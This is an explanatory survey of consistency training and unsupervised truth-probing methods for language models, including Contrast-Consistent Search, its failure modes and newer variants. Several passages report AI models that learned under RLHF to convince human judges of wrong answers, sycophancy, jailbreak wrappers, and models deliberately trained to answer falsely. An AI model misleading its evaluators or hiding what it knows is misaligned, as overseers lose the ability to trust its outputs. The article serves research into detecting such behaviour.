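# Consistency training for language models without human preference labels, and its adversarial variants

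## What consistency training is and why it does without labels

Consistency training is a family of methods that train language models using agreement between answers as the training signal. A model answers the same question several times or in several wordings, or judges both a statement and its opposite, and training pushes the answers to be consistent without anyone marking them right or wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) use the term for any procedure that encourages similar outputs, or similar internal representations, across related inputs or repeated samples without labelled target outputs.

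Consistency training is attractive partly because human labels are expensive, while a model can generate as many answers as needed for comparison. The larger hope is that it will help train models on tasks for which people cannot provide good labels.

### How human judgement enters a model

A language model is first trained only to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. The result, called a base model or pretrained model, does not reliably follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares one small model before and after instruction training. The base version continues a request as if it were a passage of text, while the later version answers it. Developers produce the later version by fine-tuning the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These examples typically pair an instruction with a good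 response. Human annotators wrote about 13,000 of them for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant.

Such examples teach a model how to respond, but not which of two passable responses is better. To teach that, annotators compare responses to the same prompt (the text that a user gives the model), and each judgment that one response is better than another is called a preference label. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these labels and can then score any response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as the proxy for that formula.

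### Where human labels fail

Training on human preference labels works as long as the annotator can tell which response is better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

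Human judgments become unreliable on outputs far shorter than a million lines. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with standard RLHF and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' false positive rate, meaning how often they approved a wrong answer, rose by 24.1% on a reading-comprehension test and by 18.3% on a programming test. Judges with much more time would presumably have caught more errors, but labelling at scale also means judging many items quickly, so the setting is fair.

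Experts with plenty of time make mistakes too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. Its score was lower at first because some of the specialists' own solutions contained subtle mistakes. These were found when the graders went back to the specialists, and every corrected solution matched the agent's. Training on the original answer key would have penalised those correct answers. Faulty keys are common enough in physics that the expert audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) has a separate category for them, "benchmark error", alongside model errors and correct answers that an automatic grader rejected.

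In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trace false outputs to the training objective. A model trained to imitate human text picks up common misconceptions, and one rewarded for text that looks true can earn that reward with false text if the raters can't check it. They argue that making the model larger probably won't help, because the problem isn't a lack of ability.

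Their solution assumes, as does much of this field, that pretraining has already left a usable representation of truth inside the network, and that it only remains to extract it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) extend this assumption to mathematical correctness and helpfulness in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use the term "unsupervised elicitation" in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* for techniques that try to extract this representation without ground-truth labels.

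Without human labels, one can look at either the model's activations or its answers. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer while it reads a text. In LLaMA3-8B, a small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes such a vector and estimates some property of the text, such as the probability that a statement is true. The model's answers can serve as pseudo-labels, which are labels that the model produces and then trains on.

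Consistency training still needs people, even without labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's research blog, Wen, Ankner and colleagues concede that their method needs a task description from a human. Someone also has to decide which answers should agree, and that decision matters a good deal.

### The general objective and its four choices

Africa and Mani write the common core of these methods as a single quantity for training to reduce:

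L = E[ d( f(x, t₁), f(x, t₂) ) ]

Here x is a question or prompt, and t₁ and t₂ are two perturbations of it or two ways of sampling an answer. f is whatever we measure from the model, d is a distance between two such measurements, and E is the average over questions and pairs of variations. The formula has no term for the correct answer.

Suppose the question is whether 91 is prime, f is the probability that the model gives to "yes", and d is the squared difference. One wording yields 0.9 and another 0.4, so the loss is (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25. Training can reduce the loss to zero by moving both probabilities to 0.9 or both to 0. Only the move to 0 is an improvement, because 91 is 7 times 13 and therefore not prime, but the loss is zero in either case.

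The formula leaves several choices open, and anyone who adopts a consistency method makes them, knowingly or not. The variation might come from a rewording, a negation, a change of answer format, a misleading remark in the prompt, or just a second random sample. The method might require agreement in the final answer, the probability behind it, the whole written response, or the activations. It might measure disagreement with a squared difference or by checking only whether two answers match.

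A developer can enforce agreement by putting the distance directly into the training loss, so that each update reduces it. Alternatively, the developer can have the model generate candidate answers, select among them with an agreement test, and fine-tune the model on those selected. Africa and Mani tested one such filter, in which the model answers a question plainly, then with step-by-step reasoning, then as structured data. The filter keeps the answer only if the plain version agrees with at least one of the other two.

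Small changes to these settings produce quite different methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT) both start from a clean prompt and a copy with biasing text added. BCT trains the model to give the same written response to both, whereas ACT trains it to produce the same activations.

### A model that answers "true" to everything

A model that gave every statement a probability of 1 would assign 1 to both "cats are mammals" and "a cat is a kind of mammal". Its loss under rewording would be zero, so training that checks only rewordings would not correct it.

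Under the negation check, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one. This fits the general formula if f is p for the statement and 1 − p for its negation. The model that scored perfectly on the previous check also gives "cats are not mammals" a probability of 1, so the two values of f are 1 and 0, and their squared difference is 1, the largest possible.

Adding a negation check is still not enough. Under a conjunction check, "P and Q" must never get a higher probability than P alone or Q alone. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes a version of this among its ten checks. The table applies all three checks to five imaginary answering rules.

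| Rule for answering | Rewording | Negation | Conjunction | Accuracy on statements and their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" to everything | passes | fails | passes | half right |
| Probability 0.5 for everything | passes | passes | passes | no answer given |
| The opposite of the truth | passes | passes | fails | all wrong |
| The truth in a world where cats are reptiles | passes | passes | passes | wrong about cats |
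| The truth | passes | passes | passes | all right |

The contrarian in the third row fails the conjunction check because, when P is true and Q is false, it rejects P but accepts "P and Q". The cats-are-reptiles rule, however, passes these checks and would pass any other logical check, because logic excludes contradictions but doesn't determine which possible world is the actual one.

Consistency is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A model that is right about everything cannot contradict itself, so a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, even when no human could say which. This makes consistency checks useful where answer keys are missing, but only if the checks are sound. If a rewording subtly changes the question, or the supposedly irrelevant text in a prompt is a patient's mention of a penicillin allergy, the right answers differ and training for agreement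 will teach a mistake.

In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. A model that answers "true" to everything passes a check for what they call semantic consistency (same meaning, same answer) but fails one for negational consistency, so reporting that a method "improves consistency" without saying which kind may mean very little. They also note that a model "may be internally consistent but factually incorrect".

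The usual argument that consistency training moves a model towards the truth appeals to the model's starting point. Many sets of answers are coherent, but some are more salient to a pretrained model than others, and the truth may be the most salient. Burns, Ye and colleagues assume that few other features in a network satisfy the logical properties that truth does. Canavan and colleagues respond with datasets in which another feature, such as the political leaning of a statement, is more salient to the model than its accuracy. On these datasets, most of the methods they tried pick out the wrong feature. Whether truth is salient enough for the method to find it is the central dispute, and it is largely an empirical one.

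Consistency does not guarantee good conduct either. Africa and Mani write that "agreement is not the same as alignment", since a model can be consistently helpful or consistently sycophantic, agreeing with whatever view the user states. They hypothesise that pressure towards consistency tends to weaken bad behaviour that appears only under some prompts, and may strengthen bad behaviour that persists across prompts.

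### Four early works and a confusing citation

People often cite four papers together in this area, although only one of them trains a language model on its own consistent labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduce Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which fits a probe to the activations for the "yes" and "no" versions of each question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, study how networks represent truth, using statements already labeled true or false. Paleka and colleagues look only at outputs, asking forecasting models for the probabilities of logically related events and measuring the contradictions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues train a model with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the base model finds mutually predictable and then fine-tunes that model on them. They ran into the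 problem from the toy example in practice, because giving every item the same label also makes the labels easy to predict from one another, and they added simple logical rules to prevent it.

The citation "Burns et al. (2023)" can refer to different papers, and only the title shows which one an author means. The CCS paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023, so some authors, including Bürger and colleagues, cite it as "Burns et al. (2023)". Collin Burns is also first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from December 2023, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. The UK AI Security Institute cites that paper as "Burns et al., 2023" in its research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) has three separate Burns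 entries for 2023 in its reference list.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

In some work, the adversary is text added to the prompt to attack the model. For example, in a clean prompt the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the hostile version, the user also suggests 14 and asks the model to confirm it. Another example is a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to drop its safety rules. Training aims to make the model respond as though the added text, or wrapper, were absent.

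In other variants, the adversary looks for contradictions. Paleka and colleagues imagine an arbitrageur who bets against a forecaster. If the forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, the arbitrageur can sell the forecaster two bets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the Democrats win and the other paying a dollar if the Republicans win. The arbitrageur collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. Finding contradictions is the hard part. The institute (AISI) points out that short problems have obvious variants, but in general the model has to discover which other questions bear on a given answer. AISI suggests that adversarial games might help. It also says that nobody knows whether agreement across any fixed-size set of questions guarantees agreement overall.

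Finally, the adversary can be the model under training. AISI asks whether consistency training could "train away adversarial, misaligned initialization", that is, repair a model that starts out with bad aims or habits. Africa and Mani study a milder version of this with model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known fault. A method that works well against hostile prompts may not help here. BCT uses the model's response to the clean prompt as its target, so if that response shows the fault, training teaches the model to show it on the other prompts too.

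## Finding a truth direction from contradictory answers

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe to read a language model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, so it is not strictly a method for training language models. It belongs in this family because the probe learns from consistency alone.

CCS looks for a direction in the space of activations, which is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation vector. The weights are chosen so that the weighted sum is high when the text is true and low when it is false. Standard statistical methods can find such a direction from labelled statements, but CCS tries to find one without labels.

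### From a question to a prediction

The method starts with a set of yes-no questions. Each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", is written twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to form a contrast pair. Exactly one half of the pair is true, and nobody needs to know which. The two endings can also be other opposites, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

The model reads each half separately, and the researcher stores one layer's activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

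One half of each pair is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is far easier to detect. A probe that relied on the ending would output 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text, which is perfectly consistent but amounts to answering "yes" to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, then do the same for the "No" texts with their own average. This centres both groups on zero, so the ending alone no longer separates them. Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, which matters less.

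The probe then turns each centred vector φ into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ·φ + b)

Here θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The "Yes" half of a pair gives p+ and the "No" half gives p−. Both p+ and 1 − p− should be the probability that the answer is "yes", but training rarely makes them exactly equal, so the method averages them and predicts "yes" if the average is above 0.5.

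### The loss in numbers

Training picks θ and b to make this quantity small, averaged over all the pairs:

(p+ − (1 − p−))² + min(p+, p−)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two outputs sum to one. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of the outputs is zero.

| p+ | p− | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Prediction for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
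| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In the first row, 0.9 differs from 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 by 0.1, so the consistency term is 0.01. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.04. The second row shows why the confidence term is needed. Without it, a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would have zero loss. A useless probe can also bring the confidence term to zero by outputting 0 for everything, but the consistency term is then at its maximum of 1, as in the third row.

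The last row swaps the outputs of the first. The loss is the same and the answer is the opposite.

The probe is quick to fit because it has only one weight per activation plus the constant. Burns and colleagues fit it ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss, so choosing a run doesn't need labels either.

### Which end means "true"

The loss is the same for a set of answers and its reverse, so CCS sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues describe a way to identify it without labels. If two statements land in different groups, one is true and the other is false, so the combined statement "the first and the second" must be false. The group that contains the combined statement is therefore the false one. This is the same conjunction check used earlier to expose the contrarian model, and it works only if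 the language model can handle conjunctions.

In their evaluations, they took the simpler approach of scoring the probe twice, with each end of the direction treated as true, and reporting the higher accuracy. Most later work also uses labels to choose the sign. This choice between two options requires very little label information, and a handful of easy questions with known answers would supply it. But it changes how to read the scores, because a probe that gets the better of two signs can never score below 50%, and a worthless one will usually score somewhat above that.

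### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all from 2022 or earlier: T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They used ten datasets covering sentiment, topic classification, logical inference, story completion, question answering and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), used 60% to fit the probe, and phrased every task in about nine ways.

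They mainly compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question with no worked examples and taking the answer it assigns the higher probability. They strengthened this baseline by shifting the threshold until the model gave each answer half the time. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the adjusted baseline 67.2%. A logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of what a linear probe could extract. These averages leave out T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

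The four-point gain is uneven across models. T5 improved by almost 13 points (58.8% to 71.5%), while RoBERTa got about two points worse. The average gain across the four models other than T5 is a little under two points.

However, the accuracy of CCS varied less than that of prompting across different phrasings of the same task, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for the baseline. CCS also transferred between tasks. A probe fitted only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% when transferred, slightly better than probes fitted separately to each dataset.

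In their most widely noticed experiment, Burns and colleagues tried to push the model towards wrong answers by putting absurd question-and-answer pairs before each question. In these pairs, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and telescopes worked by beams from the eye. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to have found knowledge in the model that its answers did not reflect.

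That reading is less certain than the figures make it seem. The prefix had little effect on the other five models. A prefix with correct answers affected UnifiedQA similarly, as the paper acknowledges, so the text may have disrupted the model simply because it was unusual. The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA was probed. Those figures come from the encoder, which reads the input. In the decoder, which produces the output, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much like the accuracy of the prompted answers.

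A less well-known test is better evidence that activations can contain information missing from the outputs. The researchers gave DeBERTa a review with the candidate label in the middle of the prompt and took both activations and outputs from the final token, where the outputs should mean little. Accuracy was 71.6% using the outputs and 93.7% using CCS on the activations. However, the task was classifying sentiment in product reviews, one of the easier tasks in the set.

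None of these models had been trained to give false answers, a limitation Burns and colleagues noted. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues addressed it by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the mistake was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high. They fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". CCS recovered 54% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, compared with 75% for the best supervised probe.

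So CCS found knowledge that the model's answers contradicted. But those probes were fitted only on prompts where the model was truthful, and selecting those prompts requires knowing when the model is truthful. When Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS on all the prompts together, which they say is how unsupervised probes were meant to be used, it recovered only 15%.

### The hidden role of balanced labels

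The original experiments all used datasets in which half the correct answers were "yes" and half were "no". *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalanced training data can stop CCS from finding the right direction, and argues that the method may therefore not be truly unsupervised.

The subtraction step is one possible cause. Suppose that along some direction every true text sits at +1 and every false text at −1, and that "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions. The "Yes" texts then average 0.8, and the "No" texts average −0.8. For a pair whose answer is "yes", subtracting these averages leaves the true text at 0.2 and the false text at −0.2. The gap between them is 0.4, whereas it would be 2 if the right answers were evenly split between "yes" and "no". The ordering is still correct, but for nine pairs in ten the signal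 is a fifth as large, and other features can easily outweigh it. If the right answer is always "yes", truth and the word "Yes" coincide exactly, and the subtraction removes both.

A developer with unlabelled questions doesn't know how evenly the correct answers are split between the two options. Negating a random half of the questions would even out the split without the developer needing the answers, provided the negated questions read naturally enough for the model to treat them like the originals. Rewriting half the questions so that the opposite answer becomes correct would also work, but only for someone who already has the answers.

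### How much the loss contributes

CCS attracted attention because its loss function encodes a logical property of truth. The experiments suggest that most of its accuracy comes from the contrast pairs.

In the original paper, Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no logical loss. For every pair, they subtracted the "No" vector from the "Yes" vector, which cancels whatever the two texts share. They then took the top principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. This variant averaged 70.1% accuracy, about one point below CCS and nearly three above zero-shot prompting.

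The two methods are more alike than they look. If A and B are the positions of the two halves along some direction, the spread of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The first two terms are large when the halves are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when one half rises as the other falls, which resembles consistency. A standard statistical tool therefore already captures most of what the CCS loss was designed to capture.

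Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, compared several losses on the same pairs, using five datasets and activations from three models. Average accuracy was 71.1% for CCS, 73.1% for the principal-component variant and 75.6% for their new loss, which rewards distance between the two halves of a pair and penalises a midpoint far from zero. They used labels to tune the weighting of these two terms, so the new loss's lead isn't a fair result for an unsupervised method. They conclude that the method's success comes from the paired data and doesn't depend on the exact loss.

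In the same comparison, randomly chosen directions averaged 63.9% accuracy, and 72.9% on DeBERTa. CCS improves on the 63.9% average by only about seven points, compared with about 23 for a supervised probe.

Fry and colleagues also question whether the probe's outputs deserve to be called probabilities. CCS predicts "yes" when the average of p+ and 1 − p− exceeds 0.5, which is the same as p+ exceeding p−. Since the sigmoid always rises, that is the same as

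θ·(φ+ − φ−) > 0

The constant b has dropped out, and only the displacement from one half of the pair to the other matters. A pair at 0.52 and 0.48 gives the same answer as a pair at 0.99 and 0.01. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, confidence was a poor guide to which probe to trust. The probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave confident outputs and was right 52.3% of the time, while the probe on the decoder gave outputs clustered near 0.5 and was right 97.8% of the time.

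### Taking the loss apart

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn, using Llama-2-7b and the five datasets on which CCS works well. They found that the consistency term, which gave the method its name, matters less than the confidence term. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term.

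The confidence term is meant to rule out the answer "0.5 to everything". Schouten and Bloem blocked that answer in two other ways, by fixing the length of the weight vector and by removing directions in which the data don't vary at all, but accuracy hardly recovered. Their explanation is that a probe is easily consistent along any direction where the activations barely vary, because every output is near 0.5 and every pair sums to about one. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, where pairs don't automatically sum to one.

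They propose measuring consistency relative to variation. Suppose the two halves of a pair sit at a and b along some direction. Their score is

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

and the best direction makes the total over all pairs as negative as possible. A pair at 3 and −3 scores −18. A pair at 0.1 and −0.1 is just as consistent in the original sense but scores only −0.02. The principal-component variant, which looks at (a − b)², has a different weakness: it gives 36 to a pair at 3 and −3, and also 36 to a pair at 6 and 0, where the halves are not opposite at all. The new score for that second pair is 0.

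Finding the best direction under this score is an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation with an exact solution. It needs no random starting point, whereas the accuracy of CCS can depend heavily on one. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 random starts, while the exact method's was 82%. Where CCS was already reliable, the two methods agreed almost perfectly.

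This work also shows that the choice of method can matter even once the pairs exist. Schouten and Bloem took activations both at the answer and at the full stop after it. At the full stop, the accuracy of the principal-component variant fell sharply on three datasets. On statements about which country a city is in, it scored 51%, where CCS typically scored 98%. The second principal component of the differences reached 97%, but a user without labels would have had no obvious reason to choose it.

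The calculation returns a ranked list of directions, each with a number for how strongly the two halves of each pair oppose each other along it. One number much larger than the rest suggests that the pairs isolate a single feature. On COPA, where the task is to pick the likelier cause or effect of an event, two numbers stood out. The top direction tracked whether the event was pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run. In theory, features other than truth can also satisfy the CCS loss, and one did here on an ordinary benchmark.

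### Newer models and longer conversations

The 2022 models were small by present standards, and later tests on larger ones give a mixed picture.

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compares probes with prompting for judging which of two texts is better. Unsupervised probes matched human raters more closely than calibrated prompting did on six datasets and four model families, except with one very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Supervised probes did better still.

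In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) fitted CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The probe separated harmful from safe statements with 75% accuracy or better in 28% of layers in models with at least two billion parameters, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. When they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", their consistency measures changed sharply, so the probe was responding to negation and not just to sentence structure. It is harder to say whether it was responding to truth, because the statements in most pairs differ in both harmfulness and truth.

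CCS probes can fail when a long conversation precedes the question. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) reimplemented CCS on Google's open model Gemma 3. They fitted it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that reached at least 90% accuracy on general factual questions asked without a preceding conversation. Then they replayed long conversations before the questions, including one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it comes to describe itself as a god. Many of these probes then scored below chance, even on general facts unrelated to the conversation.

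The model still answered about 95% of such questions correctly, even though the probe failed. The opposite happened in the 2022 prefix experiment, where the outputs got worse but the probe stayed accurate. In the conversations where this probe failed, supervised probes still classified general facts correctly and reversed true and false only on the topics under discussion.

### CCS beside a method that trains the model

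Wen and colleagues ran CCS as a baseline for Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), their method of fine-tuning a model on mutually predictable labels. They used three tasks: judging whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct (GSM8K-verification), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). The zero-shot figures are their approximate accuracies for the base models without fine-tuning.

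| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The CCS column gives best-case accuracies. Accuracy varied strongly from layer to layer, and Wen and colleagues report the best layer for each task, with the better of the two signs. Both choices require labels. After that much selection, 53% accuracy on a choice between two responses is hard to distinguish from guessing.

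In another respect the comparison favours ICM, because ICM can adjust all the model's weights, while CCS has only one linear probe on one layer. The comparison doesn't include a supervised probe on the same activations, which would show how much of the gap comes from that limit and how much from the lack of labels. On the maths task, CCS scores 19 points above prompting, so it clearly finds something. On TruthfulQA it gains three points while ICM gains about 31, so the knowledge was evidently in the model and the probe missed most of it. Wen and colleagues blame the constraint, because too many prominent features besides the truth take opposite values on the two halves of a pair.

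## Whether the direction found is truth

Wen and colleagues blamed the weak results of CCS on the number of features that take opposite values on the two halves of a pair. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) had already proved an extreme version of this point, that any yes/no property of a question, however irrelevant, can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

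### A zero-loss probe for any property

Take some property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Now imagine a probe that outputs h on the "Yes" half of each pair and 1 − h on the "No" half. Both terms of its loss are zero:

Consistency: (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

Confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because h is either 0 or 1

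The probe's prediction, the average of p+ and 1 − p−, is also h, so the probe answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Paris in Italy?" both have 14 letters, so it answers "yes" to both, and its wrong answer about Paris does not increase the loss.

Imperfect probes have the same problem. As the previous section showed, swapping a probe's two outputs on a question reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged. One can swap the outputs on some questions and not others, and so turn any probe into another with the same loss and any chosen set of answers. Farquhar and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a slightly corrected version of the loss.

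The paper acknowledges that its proof establishes only that such probes exist as mathematical functions; training might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to express them. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and a network is unlikely to track whether a question has an even number of letters.

Requiring the probe to be linear is a weaker safeguard than it looks, though. A probe on LLaMA3-8B has 4,096 weights, while Burns and colleagues fitted each of their probes on at most 600 pairs, or 1,200 texts. With more weights than texts, some linear probe will fit almost any labelling of the training questions. It will do better than chance on new questions only if the labelling matches a property that the network represents, and the loss function doesn't determine which of those properties the probe learns.

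Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a reason to expect a language model to have a direction for truth. They start from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two will predict the next word better. They built a one-layer model in which this happened. It first memorised individual facts, then over a longer period learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly. But the same mechanism should work for anything that neighbouring statements share, such as the author's politics, so it doesn't explain why the truth direction should be the most prominent.

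### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which feature the training finds in practice. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and two 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, one instruction-tuned. They fitted 50 CCS probes per setting from different random starts and reported all of them, not just the one with the lowest loss. They also tried two methods that have no logical loss, the principal-component variant and k-means, a standard clustering method.

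In one experiment, the model read each film review twice, once followed by the label "positive" and once by "negative". The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of both versions for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with them. The principal-component variant and k-means mostly sorted the pairs by the added word instead, and a substantial share of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. The instruction-tuned T5 was less affected.

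Examples in real datasets don't end with random fruit names, so the researchers also tested a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. It then asked "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla, while the researchers used five for the instruction-tuned T5.

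Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one earlier in the prompt, rather than finding Alice's beliefs inside the model. The prompt also makes it unclear which answer is right, because in a text where everyone copies Alice, "I think it is positive" is plausibly the true ending whenever Alice thinks so.

A third experiment kept Alice's opinion implicit. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and in the worked examples Alice chose wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The principal-component variant and k-means mostly stayed correct. The result looks fragile, since Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised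 Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment on three other models and got high accuracy from CCS throughout.

In another test, on TruthfulQA, the researchers varied only the wording of the prompt. Telling Chinchilla to take each question literally and avoid common myths improved the unsupervised probes, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". If the probes only detected the model's knowledge, this instruction shouldn't matter. A developer without labels can't tell which wording gives the better probe.

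Supervised logistic regression worked well in all these experiments, so the model still represented the review's sentiment in a form that a linear probe could read. The unsupervised methods found a different feature instead.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a better consistency check would fix this, because a capable model can simulate other people's beliefs, and a coherent person's beliefs pass the same logical checks as the model's knowledge. Burns had suggested in 2022 that only a few such features would exist, so a developer could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that predicting internet text rewards a model for representing many superstitions and the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Neither side has counted these features, though one example is the political leaning that misled the methods in Canavan and colleagues'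 tests.

### Removing the distraction by clustering

The banana result is puzzling at first. The added word is the same in both halves of a pair, so it should cancel when the probe compares them. Laurito and colleagues explain it by supposing that the model represents combinations of features as well as single ones. Suppose some direction takes these values:

| Added word | Half ending in "positive" | Half ending in "negative" |
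|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

The two halves of every pair have opposite values along this direction, so its CCS loss is low, and the sign of the "positive" half shows which word was added. The usual centring step doesn't remove the direction, because the "positive" halves already average zero along it across the dataset. Truth has the same structure, with the "positive" half at +1 if the review is favourable and −1 if it isn't. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two directions, so CCS finds whichever is more prominent.

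Their fix, cluster normalisation, first averages the activations of the two halves of each pair. Truth cancels in this average, because one half is true and the other false, but the added word does not. A clustering algorithm therefore groups the pairs by features such as the added word. The researchers then centre and rescale each cluster separately. In the "Banana" cluster, all the "positive" halves have a value of +1 on the distracting feature, so subtracting their average leaves zero. The truth signal remains because the cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

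The balance of correct answers therefore matters within each cluster, not just across the dataset. The algorithm accepted clusters of as few as five pairs. If either answer is equally likely to be correct in each pair, a cluster of five will split four to one or worse more than a third of the time. In a lopsided cluster, centring removes most of the truth signal along with the distraction.

The table shows average accuracies on Mistral-7B, an open model. "PC" is the principal-component variant. The last two rows use a set of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions.

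| Prompt | CCS | CCS, clustered | PC | PC, clustered | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a random word | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Review with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Claim, plain wording | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Claim, "Professor Smith" wording | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

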